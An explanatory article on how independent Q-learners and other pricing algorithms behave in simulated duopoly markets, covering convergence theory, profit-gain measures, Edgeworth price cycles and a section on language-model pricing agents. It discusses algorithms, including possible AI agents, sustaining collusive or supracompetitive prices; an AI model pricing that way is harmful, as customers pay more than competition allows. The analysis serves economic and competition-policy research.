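# Independent Q-learners in pricing games and what they tell us about AI agents that set prices

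## Pricing games and independent Q-learners

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set a product's price, usually to raise the seller's profit. It is common in online shops, hotels, airlines and petrol retailing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of about a third of the 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon. Competition authorities worry about markets where rivals all use such software. Each program adjusts to a market that the other programs are changing, and prices may end up higher than competition would normally allow, even though the sellers never agreed to raise them. Economists and computer scientists have studied whether and why this happens mostly in simulated markets. Most of the simulated sellers use Q-learning, although Bichler and colleagues see little evidence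 that it is widespread in real pricing.

Sellers use several kinds of pricing software. The simplest is a fixed repricing rule, such as "stay one cent below the cheapest rival". Commercial services let sellers add triggers and schedules to these rules, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) quotes one provider's advice to make the most aggressive moves in competitors' off-hours. A trained learner instead tries prices, records the profits and shifts towards those that have been profitable. The learning programs sellers rely on are often much simpler than the deep learning behind modern AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). The newest kind is the language-model pricing agent, a large language model that reads market records and instructions and outputs a price or a pricing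 plan. Its goal is written in a prompt, whereas a standard learner has a payoff formula or a fixed update rule (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026, *How language model agents reshape price competition*). Vendors already publish blueprints for agents that prepare price changes for a human operator to approve.

A finding about Q-learners applies to these other programs only if they share its cause. Some causes may be specific to a learner that fills in a table one cell at a time, while others would affect any agent that adapts to a rival that is also adapting. To tell them apart, we need a market we can calculate by hand and a learner simple enough that we can examine each part.

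### The test market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, set up the market that much of the later work reuses. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. In every period both pick a price at the same moment, customers choose, each seller collects its profit, and the next period begins. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the prices are $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller 1 serves this share of the customers:

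$$q_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

Its profit is $(p_1-1)\,q_1$. The 2 is the product's quality. The 0.25 measures how much customers care about differences other than price (the smaller it is, the more readily they switch), and the 1 in the denominator accounts for people who buy nothing. Demand isn't random, so the two prices determine both profits.

Suppose first that the game lasts a single period. The Nash price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, is 1.473. Each seller then serves 47% of the customers and earns 0.2229. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is 1.925. At that price each seller serves only 36% of the customers but earns 0.3375, which is 51% more than at the Nash price. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, also work out the mixed case, where one seller charges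 the monopoly price and the other charges the Nash price. The seller with the lower price serves 78% of the customers and earns 0.3679, while the other serves 13% and earns 0.1180.

| Seller 1's profit | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.473 | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

In either column of the table, a seller earns more at the lower price, but both sellers earn less when both choose it than when both choose the higher price. With only these two prices available, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. In the full market, the most profitable response to a rival at 1.925 is a price of about 1.66, which is above the Nash price and earns a profit of about 0.41 under the demand formula. The gain from undercutting is then more than twice as large as in the table.

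When the game is repeated, a seller that cuts its price today can lose profit later. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. If both sellers charge the monopoly price and any cut brings the Nash price forever after, a seller that cuts earns 0.41 once and 0.2229 in each later period, instead of 0.3375 in every period. According to Calvano and colleagues, this threat is strong enough to deter a cut when δ is above about 0.4. Their simulations use 0.95.

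Economists reserve the word collusion for high prices sustained by strategies that reward high prices and punish cuts. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause, even if it results from a mistake. The theory of repeated games shows that patient sellers can sustain a range of prices, including the Nash price. It doesn't predict which price a particular pair of sellers will reach, and simulation is one way to find out.

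### Q-learning step by step

Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning in 1989 as a way to learn by trial and error which action is worth most in each situation. An independent Q-learner applies the method to its own profits and treats the rival as part of the environment. It starts with no information about the demand formula or the rival's costs.

The learner keeps a table. Each row is a state, meaning the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period, and each column is a price the seller could charge now. Calvano and colleagues allow fifteen evenly spaced prices, from 1.428 (a little below Nash) to 1.970 (a little above monopoly), which gives 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds the learner's current estimate of the discounted total profit from charging that price in that state and the best-rated price in each later period. For scale, a seller that earned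 the Nash profit forever would collect a discounted total of 0.2229 / (1 − 0.95), or about 4.46, and one that earned the monopoly profit forever would collect 6.75.

Every period the learner goes through the same loop:

1. It finds the row for the last pair of prices.
2. With probability ε it picks one of the fifteen prices at random. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest value in the row.
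3. It observes its profit and the rival's new price, and so knows which row comes next.
4. It revises the one cell it has just used and leaves the other 3,374 alone.

The revision in the last step follows a single formula:

$$Q \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q+\alpha\,(\text{profit}+\delta\cdot\text{best next }Q)$$

Here "best next Q" is the highest value in the row for the new state, and the learning rate α is the weight on the newest observation. With α = 0.15, the updated estimate is 85% the old estimate and 15% the newest observation.

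Take a learner that charges the monopoly price from a cell that holds 4.0, with δ = 0.95 and a best next value of 4.5. If the rival also charges the monopoly price, the profit is 0.3375 and the new entry is 0.85 × 4.0 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 4.5) = 4.092. If the rival undercuts to 1.473, the profit is 0.1180 and the entry becomes 4.059. (An undercut also leads to a different next row, whose best value need not be 4.5. Keeping it at 4.5 isolates the effect of the profit.)

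The same price in the same state therefore leads to a different value in the cell depending on what the rival did, and the table does not record which kind of rival produced that value. After one update the difference is only 0.033, but over many updates the cell moves towards 4.61 if the rival always matches and towards 4.39 if it always undercuts. If another cell in that row stood at 4.5, the learner would eventually rate the monopoly price above the other price in the first case and below it in the second.

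The learner sometimes picks at random in step 2 because a cell it never tries keeps its starting value, however wrong. This scheme is called ε-greedy exploration. It reduces the learner's profit somewhat and adds noise to the rival's observations. Calvano and colleagues begin with purely random prices and let the exploration rate decay as $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$. In their representative setting, β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the learner still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and just under 2% after a million.

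The learner needs this much time because the table doesn't generalise. It treats prices as unordered labels, so a profit at a price of 1.66 doesn't change the estimate for 1.70. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that visiting each cell twenty times on average would take 67,500 periods even if the learner only explored. The learner also needs a long stretch in which both sellers mostly charge the prices they rate best, because there is no punishment to learn about while a rival is pricing at random.

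### What the single-learner guarantee assumes

For a learner alone in its environment there is a theorem. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries converge, with probability 1, to the true values, from which the learner can read off an optimal strategy. The proof asks for bounded rewards, a lookup table, and a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. It also asks that the learning rates for each cell shrink at a suitable pace:

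$$\sum_t \alpha_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2<\infty$$

The first sum ensures that the learner can move away from its starting values, however bad they are, and the second ensures that random noise averages out. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem and explains why the learner has only one target to converge to. The equation that defines the true values is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two different tables brings them closer together, so only one table can satisfy it.

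The theorem also assumes that the average reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action, and that this relationship never changes. This holds if the rival follows a fixed strategy based on last period's prices. It also holds if the rival always picks at random from the fifteen prices. In that case, den Boer and colleagues calculate that the learner's best choice is to charge 1.583 in every state, because its actions don't influence the rival's next price.

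A rival that learns violates the assumption, because its response to a given pair of prices depends on its own table of 3,375 entries. The first learner can't see those entries, and they keep changing, partly because of the first learner's prices. As the rival explores less, 1.583 stops being the right answer, and the new answer depends on what the rival has learned in the meantime. Calvano and colleagues attribute the lack of general convergence results for Q-learning in games to this problem. Existing theorems on mutual learning cover restricted cases.

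The standard experiment departs from the theorem's conditions in two other ways. It holds α constant, so the squared learning rates don't have a finite sum. Its exploration rate also decays exponentially, so each learner makes only a finite number of random picks (about 250,000 at β = 4 × 10⁻⁶), and nothing ensures that it keeps trying every price in every state. The theorem would therefore not apply even if the rival's strategy were fixed. Q-learners may still do well under these conditions, but researchers have to check afterwards whether they did.

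### Three meanings of "converged"

That check usually takes the form of asking whether the simulation has converged, and researchers use the word for at least three things.

Convergence can mean that strategies stop changing. A learner's strategy is its list of top-rated prices, one for each state. Calvano and colleagues declare convergence when neither learner's list has changed for 100,000 consecutive periods, and they stop any run that hasn't converged after a billion periods. The ratings may still change, as long as the top-rated price in each state stays the same.

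Another is that prices stop changing, which doesn't follow from the first. Once both strategies are fixed and exploration has ended, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 pairs, so prices must eventually return to an earlier pair and repeat the same sequence from then on. That sequence may last one period, which is a constant price, or longer, which is a price cycle. Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, froze the strategies of Q-learners after training in a related market and still observed late price changes in 882 of 960 runs. Tadigotla also points out that a steady price doesn't prove that the entries in the table have settled.

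The third and most demanding meaning is that the strategies are best responses to each other, so neither seller could earn more by changing its strategy if the rival's did not change. Calvano and colleagues test for this by fixing the rival's final strategy. This restores the single-agent problem, which they can solve exactly, and they compare the solution with what the learner does. If both learners pass in the states that their prices visit, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Passing in all 225 states is a much stricter test, since it includes situations that never come up.

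A small example shows that the three don't always occur together. Suppose 1.473 and 1.925 are the only prices, and both sellers have settled on charging whatever the rival charged last period. Neither strategy ever changes. If both start at 1.925, they stay there, and neither could do better. If both start at 1.473, the price is just as steady, but either seller could do better by moving to 1.925 for good. It would earn less for one period, then the rival would follow, and its total discounted profit would be 6.53 instead of 4.46. If one starts high and the other low, they swap prices every period forever. The seller whose turn it is to undercut would get a total of 4.92, but it would get 6.75 if it kept the high price.

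### Profit gain

To compare how well the sellers do in the end, most studies put their average profit $\bar\pi$ on a scale that runs from the Nash profit $\pi^N$ to the monopoly profit $\pi^M$. The result is the profit gain:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}=\frac{\bar\pi-0.2229}{0.1146}$$

The second expression is for the test market. A Δ of 0 is the Nash outcome and a Δ of 1 is the monopoly outcome. Conjeaud and colleagues call the same quantity a collusion index, which is a stronger name than the formula supports. The two sellers who keep swapping prices earn 0.243 on average, for a score of 0.17, even though each could do better by changing its strategy. Rounding can also raise the score. The exact Nash price isn't among the fifteen available prices, and Calvano and colleagues estimate a gain of about 0.10 if the sellers end up at the next price above it.

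The price of 1.583 is more troubling. It is the best reply to a rival that prices at random, and it involves no reward or punishment, but if both sellers charged it, each would earn 0.266 and Δ would be 0.38. Calvano and colleagues report average Δ values of 0.70 to 0.90, which are too high to be explained by the mistake of treating a rival as random. Deciding whether they amount to collusion still requires examining the strategies.

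## Why agents that learn against each other may never settle

Two sellers that learn at the same time keep changing each other's best strategy. Suppose seller A finds that it earns more by undercutting seller B. B's profits fall, so B revises its estimates and changes its price. A's new price was suited to B's old one, so A has to adjust again, which gives B another reason to change. In this moving-target problem, each seller responds sensibly to its own experience, but that experience comes from a rival that has since changed. The sellers' adjustments can die out, repeat in a cycle or grow, depending on the game and on how each seller adjusts.

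### A game that spirals outward

Two shops each hold a weekly sale, on either Saturday or Sunday. The large shop does better when both choose the same day, because it draws customers away from the small one. The small shop does better when the days differ. Whatever they choose, one of them would have done better by switching days, so the only equilibrium is for each to pick a day at random with even odds. Game theorists call this game matching pennies.

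Let x be the amount by which the large shop's probability of choosing Saturday exceeds one half, and let y be the same for the small shop. When the small shop leans towards Saturday, the large shop gains by leaning the same way, in proportion to y. When the large shop leans towards Saturday, the small shop gains by leaning away, in proportion to x. If both adjust at once with step size η, then

$$(x,\;y)\;\rightarrow\;(x+\eta y,\;\;y-\eta x)$$

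and the squared distance from equilibrium becomes

$$(x+\eta y)^2+(y-\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Unless the shops start at exactly even odds, every step takes them further from that equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step. Shops that start at a distance of 0.1 circle the equilibrium about five times and reach the edge after about 320 steps. At that point, one of them picks the same day every week.

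Smaller steps slow the spiral, and steps that shrink over time can stop it from widening. The distance stays bounded if the squared step sizes have a finite sum, but the shops keep circling forever if the step sizes themselves have an infinite sum. Watkins and Dayan placed these same two conditions on the learning rate, where they help to guarantee that a single learner converges.

Each shop adjusts a single number instead of a table and knows exactly how that number affects its profit, so noise, exploration and a lack of generalisation can't explain why the shops fail to settle.

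### Gradient learners and Q-learners

The shops follow gradient ascent: each moves its strategy in the direction that currently raises its expected payoff fastest. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) analyzes such learners in all games with two players and two actions each. It assumes that both players know the payoffs and see each other's current probabilities, and that the steps are infinitely small or shrink at a suitable rate. The strategies then either converge to a Nash equilibrium or circle forever. If they circle, each player's average payoff still converges to what it would earn at some Nash equilibrium. The result applies to players that each adjust one probability directly, not to Q-learners, which update a table of estimated values, and it doesn't cover games with more than two actions per player.

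Circling requires the two players to react to each other in opposite ways, as the shops do. Sellers choosing between 1.473 and 1.925 in the test market don't react this way, because the lower price earns more whatever the rival charges. Gradient learners with no memory of past prices therefore both move to the lower price, which is the Nash price, and stay there.

Q-learners can behave differently in the same games. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) studies learners with a fixed exploration rate and infinitely small learning steps. The learners have no memory of earlier rounds, so each one's table has just two entries, one per action.

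| Game | Gradient learners | ε-greedy Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Circle forever | Settle at even odds |
| Bach or Stravinsky: both gain by coordinating but prefer different options | Settle on one option | Settle on one option |
| Spoiled Child: a parent spoils or punishes, a child behaves or misbehaves | Circle forever | Never settle |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Settle on mutual defection | Settle there or keep cycling, depending on starting values |

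An ε-greedy learner updates the table entry for its top-rated action in most rounds and the entry for the other action only when it explores, so the lower-rated action can keep an outdated value for a long time. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each when both players cooperate, 1 each when both defect, and 4 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator when only one defects, this uneven updating can produce an irregular cycle. Both players start by rating cooperation higher. Occasional exploration raises the value of defecting until one of them switches to it. The other player's estimates for both actions then fall until defecting looks better to it whatever its opponent does, and it defects too. That lowers the first defector's estimates, and both players rate cooperation higher again.

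In one such run the players averaged about 2.75 and 2.45 a round, compared with 1 each at the Nash equilibrium. They had no memory of earlier rounds, so neither could follow a strategy of punishing defection, and their high payoffs weren't collusion in the economic sense. Wunder and colleagues trace the loss of guaranteed convergence to one property of the game, that some pair of actions gives both players more than the Nash equilibrium does. Every pricing game in which sellers could profit from a joint price rise has that property.

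### What no adjustment rule can guarantee

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no learning rule in a very broad class, called uncoupled rules, converges to the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on its own payoff function and on what everyone is currently doing, but not on the other players' payoff functions. The theorem covers deterministic, smooth rules in continuous time that respond only to the current strategies. It holds whether or not the players try to raise their payoffs, and whether or not they store what they learn in tables.

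The proof uses a game with three players who each have two actions. Player 1 gains by doing the opposite of player 2, player 2 by doing the opposite of player 3, and player 3 by doing the opposite of player 1. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 0.5. A small change to player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium so that player 1 must play its first action with probability 0.52, say, while the others stay at 0.5. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must keep player 1 at 0.52 there. But player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, and an uncoupled rule can't respond to player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at 0.52 in the original game when the others are at 0.5, even though its equilibrium probability in that game is 0.5. The same argument applies to the other two players, so none of them corrects its own error, and some small deviations from equilibrium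 therefore grow.

*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that, with randomness and a memory of two periods, an uncoupled rule can reach an equilibrium in every game that has one in which nobody randomises. Under this rule, a player repeats its action if everyone has played the same actions for two periods and its own action is a best reply. Otherwise it picks at random. The players therefore search at random until they happen to play an equilibrium twice in a row. With three sellers and fifteen prices each, hitting one particular combination twice in a row by chance takes about 11 million periods on average.

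Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, dropped the uncoupled condition and considered learning rules that may use every player's payoffs, as long as the rules are continuous, deterministic and memoryless. They found a game with three actions per player in which every such rule has starting points that don't lead to a Nash equilibrium. This is because the game's equilibria form a closed loop, and a continuous flow can't carry every point of a solid region onto a loop inside it. For example, if a flow pushes the points of a disc out to its rim, there must be at least one point that never gets there. This result also doesn't assume that the agents learn with a table.

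That game is degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain exact ties that almost any small change would break. Milionis and colleagues show that in games without such ties, a rule that calculates an equilibrium and moves straight towards it does converge. They also prove that there is a neighbourhood of games in which no rule of the kind they study has a set of long-run outcomes that exactly matches the set of approximate equilibria. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras point out that the original theorem also relies on a strict definition of convergence, and argue that the real obstacle is computation. After seventy years of attempts, nobody knows a rule that needs little computation at each step and reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. They conjecture that such a rule would imply an efficient method for computing Nash equilibria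 in general.

These theorems are all about guarantees that hold across many games, so they don't imply that two sellers in a particular market will fail to settle. The one-period version of the test market has a single Nash price that anyone with the demand formula can calculate, and gradient learners easily found the equilibrium of the market's two-price version.

### Conditions under which learners settle

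In some games, the players' interests align closely enough that they can settle even while each adapts to the others. In a potential game, a single function rises whenever any one player makes a change that benefits itself, so a series of such changes can't return to its starting point. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player potential games among the exceptions to their theorem, along with two-player zero-sum games such as matching pennies. The sale-day spiral therefore comes from using simple gradient steps, and other uncoupled rules avoid it.

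Another remedy is to make each learner respond less sharply. Suppose each shop also moves back towards even odds at each step by 0.1η times its current deviation, where η is the step size. Each step then multiplies the squared distance from even odds by (1 − 0.1η)² + η². With η = 0.1, this factor is about 0.990, compared with 1.01 without the pull, so a weak pull is enough to turn the outward spiral inward.

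Exploration can make Q-learners settle when they choose higher-rated actions more often but never with certainty, which is called softmax or Boltzmann exploration. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) proves that such learners converge to a single resting point in one-shot games if all of them explore enough. Any positive amount of exploration is enough in potential games and in zero-sum games played on a network. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) gives a matching result for competitive games. These learners store a separate value for each action, as in a one-row table.

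The resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which all players still make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more. It can lie far from the Nash equilibrium when the players explore a lot. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports that behaviour varies below a critical exploration rate, and that this rate rises with the number of players. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) cites evidence that, when players explore little, chaos becomes more likely as their number grows. The standard pricing experiment uses ε-greedy exploration that fades to zero, so these guarantees don't cover it.

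In Arslan and Yüksel's *Decentralized Q-Learning* (2015), all players hold their strategies fixed during long exploration phases and revise them only between phases. Each learner therefore faces a stationary problem during a phase, which is what single-agent Q-learning requires. The players reach an equilibrium with probability 1 in weakly acyclic games, where some sequence of one-player improvements leads to equilibrium from any starting point. Meylahn's *Quantifying the likelihood of collusion by provably convergent reinforcement learning* (2024) shows that the prisoner's dilemma with one period of memory is such a game. But ordinary independent sellers have no reason to synchronise their experiments this way.

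Learners that don't use a table can also converge. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) proves this for games with linear responses and quadratic costs. Each player fits a model by least squares, without observing its opponents or including them in the model. How fast the players converge depends partly on how quickly each one's exploration fades.

### Regret and the time average

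A different approach gives up on steady behaviour and asks only that a learner do well in hindsight. Let $a_t$ be a seller's price in period t, $r_t$ its rival's price and π the seller's profit. External regret compares the seller's total profit with what the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices:

$$\text{external regret}=\max_b\sum_t\big[\pi(b,r_t)-\pi(a_t,r_t)\big]$$

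Swap regret allows a separate correction for each price, such as "charge 1.66 every time I charged 1.70, and leave everything else alone". The function φ below assigns a replacement to each price:

$$\text{swap regret}=\max_\phi\sum_t\big[\pi(\phi(a_t),r_t)-\pi(a_t,r_t)\big]$$

Swap regret is at least as large as external regret, because one possible φ replaces every price with the same b. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per period shrinks to zero. These definitions depend only on the record of choices and profits, so they apply to a table, a neural network or a person.

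Both formulas take the rival's past prices as given and ignore how the rival would have reacted to a different price. Two sellers that stayed at the monopoly price of 1.925 forever would each have an external regret of about 0.07 a period, since charging 1.66 would have earned 0.41 instead of 0.3375. The threat that a rival would punish a price cut might make it sensible to stay at 1.925, but it wouldn't reduce the regret.

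If every player has vanishing swap regret, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator such as a traffic light draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player its own part, and no player gains by doing something else. If the players have only vanishing external regret, the frequencies approach the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria, where no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always take one action. Real players don't need a mediator, because the guarantee is only about how often each combination occurred. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria even though they can't always reach Nash equilibria.

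Milionis and colleagues point out that average play can converge while the actual play diverges, repeats or is chaotic. The circling shops choose Saturday half the time on average, but their probabilities almost never both equal one half. Customers pay the price on the day they buy, so a converging average doesn't give them steady prices.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) shows how to take a learning rule whose average play converges and build a new uncoupled rule whose actual play converges, for a large family of games. In two-player zero-sum games where each player sees only the payoff of the action it took, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds. That guarantee doesn't cover pricing games, which aren't zero-sum because both sellers gain from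 higher prices.

### Too many places to settle

When sellers remember past prices, learners that do settle can settle on very different outcomes. By the folk theorem of repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any combination of average payoffs that is feasible and gives each player more than the others could hold it down to. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to Q-learning. For every such combination, there is an equilibrium with payoffs close to it that uses only a limited number of past periods and is strict, meaning that any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff. If independent Q-learners start with Q-tables close enough to those of this equilibrium, and their learning rates are small enough and shrink over time, then their top-rated actions never change, with probability as close to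 1 as desired.

In a strict equilibrium, the equilibrium action in each state beats the alternatives by a margin, so small errors in a learner's table of values don't change its choice. Each learner's rival then keeps the same strategy, and the learner's estimates can improve as they would against a fixed rival. This theorem assumes a table, but a companion theorem reaches a similar conclusion for gradient-type learners, which adjust the probabilities of their strategies directly without one. The stability therefore comes from the repeated game and doesn't require Q-learning.

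The range of stable outcomes is very wide. In the test market, a seller can earn about 0.204 a period even if its rival always charges the lowest price on the grid. For two sellers that earn the same profit, the result therefore allows every profit gain from just above −0.16, which is worse than competition (0), to about 1, which is full monopoly, and no simulated profit gain in that range could contradict it.

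Predicting the outcome would require knowing the size of each outcome's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave this to future work, but they still conclude that algorithmic collusion is an inherent feature of learning by several agents. The theorem is local, so it can't support that conclusion. It shows that learners already close to collusion can stay there, as can learners already close to the competitive price.

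Other proofs cover particular starting points. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that Q-learners can learn to cooperate under conditions that include optimistic starting values and one table shared by both players. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, give each seller its own table, initially filled with zeros. With positive probability, the sellers settle on a high price because they never happen to try undercutting it. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so which of the two prices they reach depends on chance during exploration. Meylahn uses basins of attraction to quantify the likelihood of collusion, but does so for the synchronised learners described above. *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024) observes that none of the algorithms that had colluded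 in experiments had a convergence guarantee.

### Whether a language model is uncoupled

A language-model pricing agent might estimate a rival's unit cost from the lowest price that rival has ever charged, or interpret a run of deep price cuts as an attempt to gain market share. Claus and Boutilier, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguish learners that ignore other agents from those that try to learn the others' strategies, and a language model can do the latter. These inferences don't make the agent coupled, because Hart and Mas-Colell let an uncoupled strategy depend on the whole history of play as well as on the player's own payoffs, and a cost estimate based on past prices is a function of that history.

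An agent is uncoupled if changing its rival's true costs, while leaving all the rival's past prices the same, would not change the price the agent sets. An agent that works only from the price record is therefore uncoupled, however sophisticated its reasoning. If its prompt includes the rival's accounts, or it knows the company from its training data, its price could change, which would make it coupled. Self-play can also make an agent coupled. The two sellers in the test market have symmetric payoff functions, so a model that assumed its rival was just like itself would know the rival's payoffs without seeing any accounts.

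Even an uncoupled language model falls outside both the 2003 theorem and Milionis and colleagues' theorem, because it reads a history and usually has some randomness in its output. Neither theorem therefore proves that such agents can't settle. But being coupled doesn't guarantee that they will. Two agents that knew all the costs and the demand formula could calculate the Nash price and charge it from the first day. In a repeated game, though, they could also justify a price of 1.60 or 1.90, and neither could tell from the other's costs which price the other would charge next.

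## How undercutting produces price cycles

Sellers that keep responding to each other's prices may never settle on a single price. One common result is an Edgeworth cycle, named after the economist Francis Edgeworth, who described it in 1925. The sellers undercut each other step by step until prices are so low that one of them jumps back to a high price, and then the undercutting starts again.

The cycle occurs only if a tiny price cut wins a large share of the customers. In the test market, customers care about more than price, so a seller that cuts its price by a cent gains only a few of them. If each seller there kept choosing its most profitable reply to the other's last price, prices would fall step by step from the monopoly price to the Nash price of 1.473 and stay there.

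### IBM's pricebots

*Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) describes an IBM research project that simulated "pricebots", programs that compete to sell an identical product such as a particular book. The main example has five sellers with no costs. The buyers' maximum prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fraction 1 − p of them will pay a price of p. If all five sellers charged p, together they would earn p(1 − p) per potential buyer, which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Each seller in a cartel that charged 0.5 would therefore earn 0.05 per potential buyer.

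A quarter of the buyers look at one seller's price, a quarter compare two, and half compare all five. The cheapest seller attracts 65% of all buyers: a fifth of those who look at one price (5% of all buyers), two fifths of those who compare two (10%), and everyone who compares all five (50%). The most expensive seller attracts only the 5% who look at its price alone.

One type of pricebot is short-sighted. It takes its rivals' current prices as given and picks whatever price earns the most until somebody else moves. Usually that means going just below the cheapest rival. The alternative is to give up on buyers who compare prices and charge 0.5 to the remaining 5%. Undercutting stops paying when the two options earn the same:

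$$0.65\,p(1-p)=0.05\times 0.25\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.0196$$

The paper gives the cheapest seller's share as 80%, but its reported price floor of 0.0196 requires a share of 65%. Once prices reach this floor, the next seller to move raises its price to 0.5. The others can then earn far more by charging just under 0.5 than by staying near the floor, so they raise their prices too and the undercutting starts again.

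No set of fixed prices would end the price war. *Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) proves this for a similar market where every buyer will pay up to the same maximum and sees either one price or all of them. If all sellers charge the maximum, or two charge the same lower price, any one of them gains by going slightly lower. If two sellers charge different prices below the maximum, the more expensive one sells only to buyers who don't compare, and it would earn more from them at the maximum. That leaves one seller below the maximum and the rest at it. But the low seller would raise its price to just below the maximum, and the others would then undercut it.

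The market has a one-period Nash equilibrium in which sellers draw their prices at random. Five pricebots that did this earned 0.0129 each, because most of their prices were close to the floor. Five short-sighted pricebots earned 0.0337 each, more than two and a half times as much. If the market price falls at a constant rate from 0.5 to 0.0196, p(1 − p) averages 0.173 over the decline, or about 0.035 per seller, which is close to the simulated figure. On the profit gain scale, with random pricing at 0 and the cartel at 1, the short-sighted sellers score 0.56. They don't learn or punish anyone, so neither the cycle nor its high profits can come from Q-learning.

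The least informed pricebots, called "derivative followers," earned even more. A derivative follower keeps moving its price in the same direction until its profit falls, then reverses. When all five sellers were derivative followers, each earned 0.0387. When one of the five was short-sighted instead, it earned 0.0690 and the other four earned 0.0225 each. Each owner would therefore gain by switching to the short-sighted program, although all five earn less once everyone has switched. Among short-sighted sellers, the one that reprices most often earns the most, because it spends more time as the cheapest. Kephart and colleagues expected an arms race in repricing speed.

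### Q-learners in the same market

A short-sighted seller ignores how its rivals will respond to its price cut. Kephart and colleagues added Q-learners to a two-seller market to see what foresight would change. Each learner's table has a row for every price the rival might currently charge. With two sellers, a buyer who compares two prices has compared them all, so 75% of buyers now see both. The cheaper seller attracts 87.5% of buyers and the other 12.5%, so the floor is about 0.037.

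Against a short-sighted rival, a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.5 learned to undercut slightly until the rival's price fell to about 0.196, then cut its own price straight to 0.037. By the shares above, this cut earns only about 0.03 until the rival moves, while undercutting slightly would earn about 0.14. But at 0.037 the rival has nothing to gain from another cut, so it raises its price to 0.5, which the Q-learner can then undercut. Skipping the least profitable part of the price war raised the Q-learner's average profit from 0.0892 to 0.1089. The rival's profit rose almost as much, to 0.1076.

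Two Q-learners facing each other are not guaranteed to converge, but with a low discount factor they typically did. Both settled on the same strategy, similar to the one a Q-learner uses against a short-sighted rival. With a moderate or high discount factor, they came close to a lopsided pair of strategies but never reached it. One seller ended each price war early with a sharp cut, and the other responded by returning to a price of 0.5. In the case the paper illustrates, with a discount factor of 0.5, prices never fell below 0.44.

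| Two sellers | Average profit of each | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both short-sighted | 0.0892 and 0.0892 | 0.62 |
| Q-learner and short-sighted seller | 0.1089 and 0.1076 | 0.82 |
| Both derivative followers | 0.1127 and 0.1127 | 0.87 |
| Both Q-learners, lopsided pair | 0.1254 and 0.1171 | 0.96 |
| Cartel | 0.125 and 0.125 | 1 |

The profit gains follow from the reported profits if a gain of 0 means the profit from random pricing, which is about 0.031 per seller here. The Q-learners' prices still cycled, but at levels high enough for the pair to earn 97% of what a cartel would.

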